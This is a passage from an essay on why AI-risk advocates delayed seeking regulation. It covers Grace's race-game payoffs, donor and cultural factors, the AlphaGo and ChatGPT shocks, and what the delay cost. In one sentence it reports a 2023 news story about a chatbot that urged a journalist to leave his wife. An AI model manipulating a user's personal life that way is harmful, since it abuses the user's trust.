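By 2022 the fear was probably exaggerated. Grace couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including taxi drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist, though raising it at a legislative hearing would be much harder. She also cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%, so the idea was no longer disreputable among experts. Neither fact shows how officials would have reacted in 2005.

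A related fear was losing friends. Many advocates were friends with people building AI, and thought those friendships would help make the laboratories careful. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see the advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She replied that AI researchers don't want to die either, so asking for caution doesn't betray them. She added that someone outside the advocates' circle could run the campaign, which would spare the friendships.

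Campos and Schiff repeat an analogy that likens AI risk advocates to environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives. They suggest that such ties may have made it harder for the movement's main organisations to fund anything hostile to the AI industry. This would explain reluctance after about 2010, when DeepMind was founded, but not earlier, when there were few such laboratories to offend.

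The fear of starting a race has a more precise form. Grace models it as a game in which two players each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building at all will destroy everything, which costs each player ten. The average payoffs to one player are:

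| | The other builds | The other waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You wait | −10 | 0 |

A player who builds alone gives up one unit and has even chances of gaining or losing ten, for an expected value of −1. Each player should therefore copy the other, so neither wants to be the first to stop when both are building or the first to start when both are waiting.

The result depends on how likely disaster is. If its probability is *p*, building alone is worth:

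−1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 9 − 20*p*

If the other player waits, building is better than waiting, which is worth 0, when *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and waiting is worth −10, so building is better when *p* is below 90%. Below 45% the players are in an ordinary arms race, and above 90% neither should build, whatever the other does.

Grace's game shows, as she intended, that a race isn't inevitable, but it also lends some support to the people who kept quiet. With her payoffs, a government that accepted the surveyed researchers' estimate of 5–10% would be well inside the range where it should build. The loss from extinction should be far larger than the game's ten units. If it were 100, building alone would be worth 9 − 110*p*, and a government would want to wait once *p* passed about 8%. Grace stresses that she made up all the payoffs, but the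 game illustrates how a half-believed warning could make officials hurry.

Fear of bad laws is the best-supported explanation because advocates wrote about it at the time. Yudkowsky expressed it in 2001 and Open Philanthropy in 2015, and in 2016 MIRI and Bostrom both advised the White House against regulating. Advocates who were only embarrassed or afraid of an AI race would have had no need to argue publicly against regulation.

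### Donors and distrust

The Singularity Institute's staff had their own reasons for avoiding governments. Its leading donor, Peter Thiel, was a libertarian who disliked regulators, but Campos and Schiff don't report that he attached political conditions to his gifts. FHI's hosts at Oxford even encouraged policy work.

Policy requests grew when the funding changed. Open Philanthropy started its AI programme around 2016, had given about $330 million to the field by 2023, and quickly increased its policy grants after ChatGPT's release. But the foundation's staff came from the same circles as the people they funded and changed their minds at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show whether the donors led or followed.

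The advocates' culture probably mattered more than their donors' politics. Many early advocates were transhumanists, who looked forward to using technology to change human nature. Grace mentions people who found it painful to seem to side with the Luddites, and others who hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Many also assumed that slowing down a technology would be radical and unheard-of. Grace thinks they were wrong, and cites restraint on human cloning and on vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

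Grace's essay covers only attempts to slow AI down, and she says she is describing her own corner of a large community. It therefore helps explain the lack of calls for a pause or a ban, but is less useful for explaining why nobody asked for milder measures such as mandatory safety reports.

Some advocates also distrusted persuasion itself. Commenters in the LessWrong thread recalled that people around MIRI had resisted mass outreach, and that MIRI thought politics was hostile to clear thinking. In 2022, only a few months before ChatGPT was released, some advocates held a contest for short arguments about AI risk. One organiser said it was very controversial on the forum because it seemed too political, although they had not meant it for political outreach.

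The advocates had also defined the danger as a technical problem. Campos and Schiff contrast them with the climate and animal welfare movements, whose founders presented their causes as social problems early on. Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with few resources, won changes from large companies by threatening them with bad publicity while negotiating with their employees, and he needed no new law or scientific breakthrough to do it. Advocates who thought AI safety depended on mathematics nobody had yet worked out saw little for the public to do.

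### Too few people

Most of the people working on AI risk were not trained in politics. A commenter in the thread described the technical researchers as "mostly computer science nerds with no particular talent at talking to people", and asked whether anyone would have wanted them to write a media plan. The commenter also listed people already doing useful public work. Rohin Shah started a newsletter on alignment research in 2018, Rob Miles started a YouTube channel in 2017, and Kelsey Piper began writing for the news site Vox in 2018. The commenter doubted that they could have done better.

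Another commenter described the shortage from inside FHI. Around 2019, its researchers noticed growing hostility between people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics, and expected it to get much worse once AI became a public issue. There were easy ways to reduce the hostility, such as visiting each other's conferences and writing papers in the other side's terms, but nobody had time. The commenter recalled dozens of subjects that each deserved an organisation of its own but got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

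These accounts show convincingly that the community was small, but not that the shortage caused the delay. Hibbard had no political experience either, yet he drafted a regulation in three days. Dafoe was a political scientist, but his group produced mostly research for its first two years. The advocates also partly caused the shortage themselves, because the Singularity Institute had looked for people who could join a team to build a safe AI. Ahmed and colleagues open their study with a typical recruit of the 2020s, a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. She would not learn how to get a bill through a committee that way.

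### AlphaGo and the missing audience

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in Seoul. British MPs were taking evidence on AI that spring, and the White House asked the public for advice in June. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the match supplied the shock that Haas thought officials often need.

The dates fit, but there is little evidence of causation in Britain or the United States. A commenter in the LessWrong thread remembered that AlphaGo had alarmed the advocates but "seemed to mostly be overlooked by the public and especially government". Officials also had other reasons to notice AI. Deep learning had greatly improved image recognition in 2012, and Google had bought DeepMind in 2014.

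In South Korea, the clearest case, the match made the government want more AI but did not create an audience for people who thought AI might end the world. Days after the match, President Park Geun-hye spoke of an "AlphaGo shock" and announced a programme of about one trillion won, or roughly $860 million, to develop AI.

Governments' lack of interest can't fully explain why the policy agenda came last. Representative Sherman was interested in 2003, and by 2016 the White House was asking for advice, but MIRI and FHI still had no demands to make of AI developers.

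ChatGPT was a much bigger shock. Campos and Schiff report that the movement then shifted much of its effort from technical research to policy. Politicians could try the technology themselves, and in early 2023 they could read in *The New York Times* about a chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife. Advocates who had expected to be laughed at found that officials wanted to meet them.

### Which explanations fit best

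Different explanations fit different periods. Until about 2014, the best explanation is that advocates believed a small group could build dangerous AI cheaply and that it would then improve too fast for anyone to react. If that was true, most policies would have been useless, and the advocates said so repeatedly. From 2015 to 2022, that belief was becoming less common, and the advocates had more money and better access to officials. Those years are better explained by the fact that they feared bad laws and that nothing they could ask for seemed sufficient. The release of ChatGPT explains why so many of them then changed their minds within a few months.

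Ridicule and the shortage of trained people probably prolonged the delay, but neither seems to have caused it. The explanation based on donors' politics has the weakest support.

Some of the explanations can't be separated with the evidence available:

- **Not knowing what to ask for, and fearing bad laws.** Both lead people to recommend more research and to say that regulation is premature. MIRI gave both reasons in the same reply to the White House.
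- **Thinking governments irrelevant, and distrusting them.** Yudkowsky held both views in 2003, and each made the other easier to accept. Someone who expects nothing good from Congress has little reason to question a theory on which Congress doesn't matter.
- **A new audience, and new beliefs.** Language models impressed officials and advocates in the same months, and MIRI gave both changes as reasons for its turn to policy.

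Private records might help explain why the policy agenda came last. If early advocates drafted requests and then shelved them, it would be more likely that they held back for fear of bad laws or ridicule. If they drafted none, it would be more likely that nobody had thought the work worth doing.

### What waiting cost

The clearest admission that leaving policy until last had a downside comes from a commenter in the LessWrong thread. The commenter appears to be Shah, because he replied to a comment that had used Shah as an example by adding "my thinking in particular", and he had chosen to work at an industry laboratory. He had expected AI safety to become mainstream, and he was satisfied with his decision to advise people who made important decisions. But he had assumed that the advocates' requests would grow gradually as more people were convinced. If he had foreseen how suddenly things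 would change, he wrote, he would have wanted the community to have "more 'huge asks' ready in advance".

Advocates could have prepared for public interest in AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wrote in the same thread that he had expected a flood of interest in 2022, partly because rich and well-connected people at a party were becoming anxious about AI. He cut back his technical work and started writing for the public, and in May 2023 his organisation published the statement that the company heads signed. One small group achieved this with about a year of preparation, though the statement asked governments for nothing specific. A detailed request would have been harder to agree on, but a group that started in 2016 would have had seven years to prepare one.

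Belfield had warned in 2020 that time was limited. Experts have most influence while an issue is new and the terms of debate are not yet set, and he expected debates about AI to become more fixed and more political. By the time the advocates wanted binding laws, they faced companies with enormous resources and were already in the quarrel with AI ethicists that FHI's researchers had predicted. Campos and Schiff think the ethicists would have been more natural allies than the AI companies, but in 2023 prominent ethics researchers attacked the call for a pause because it emphasised extinction.

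Transformer makes a harsher claim about a 2026 attack that the campaign group PauseAI condemned. It suggests violence may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about AI before building a broad coalition that could turn their fear into political action. One attack is weak evidence for this, because large, well-organised movements have violent followers too.

The advocates' work while they waited may have done more harm than the delay itself. *What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of alignment research, argues that this research helped the three leading AI companies advance towards AGI in the name of safety. The best-known example is training models on human feedback. Christiano helped develop this method at OpenAI as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million. Defenders of the grant say that the company would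 have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety, and they may well be right. But a movement that had spent those years asking for limits on AI companies would at least have had less reason to help them.

Some people did do useful work during the quiet years, however. A commenter who had moved to Washington knew ten to twenty people there who worked mainly on AI policy, and had met around a hundred more. Most had started before 2022, in ordinary jobs at think tanks or in government, and the commenter thought they had helped to restrict China's supply of AI chips. They tended to put the risk of extinction at 0.5–10%, against 30% or more on LessWrong, so they preferred measures that would be useful even if extinction was never likely. At FHI, Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, and the former FHI commenter said that people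 at the United Nations read it.

Waiting also kept the advocates from committing to bad ideas, such as the goal that Hibbard's draft would have made compulsory. Before deep learning, nobody knew what kind of machine a law should cover, so the delay probably did little harm. It did more harm after 2015, when the advocates had money, famous supporters and invitations from two governments, and could have asked for a reporting law that they could later revise.
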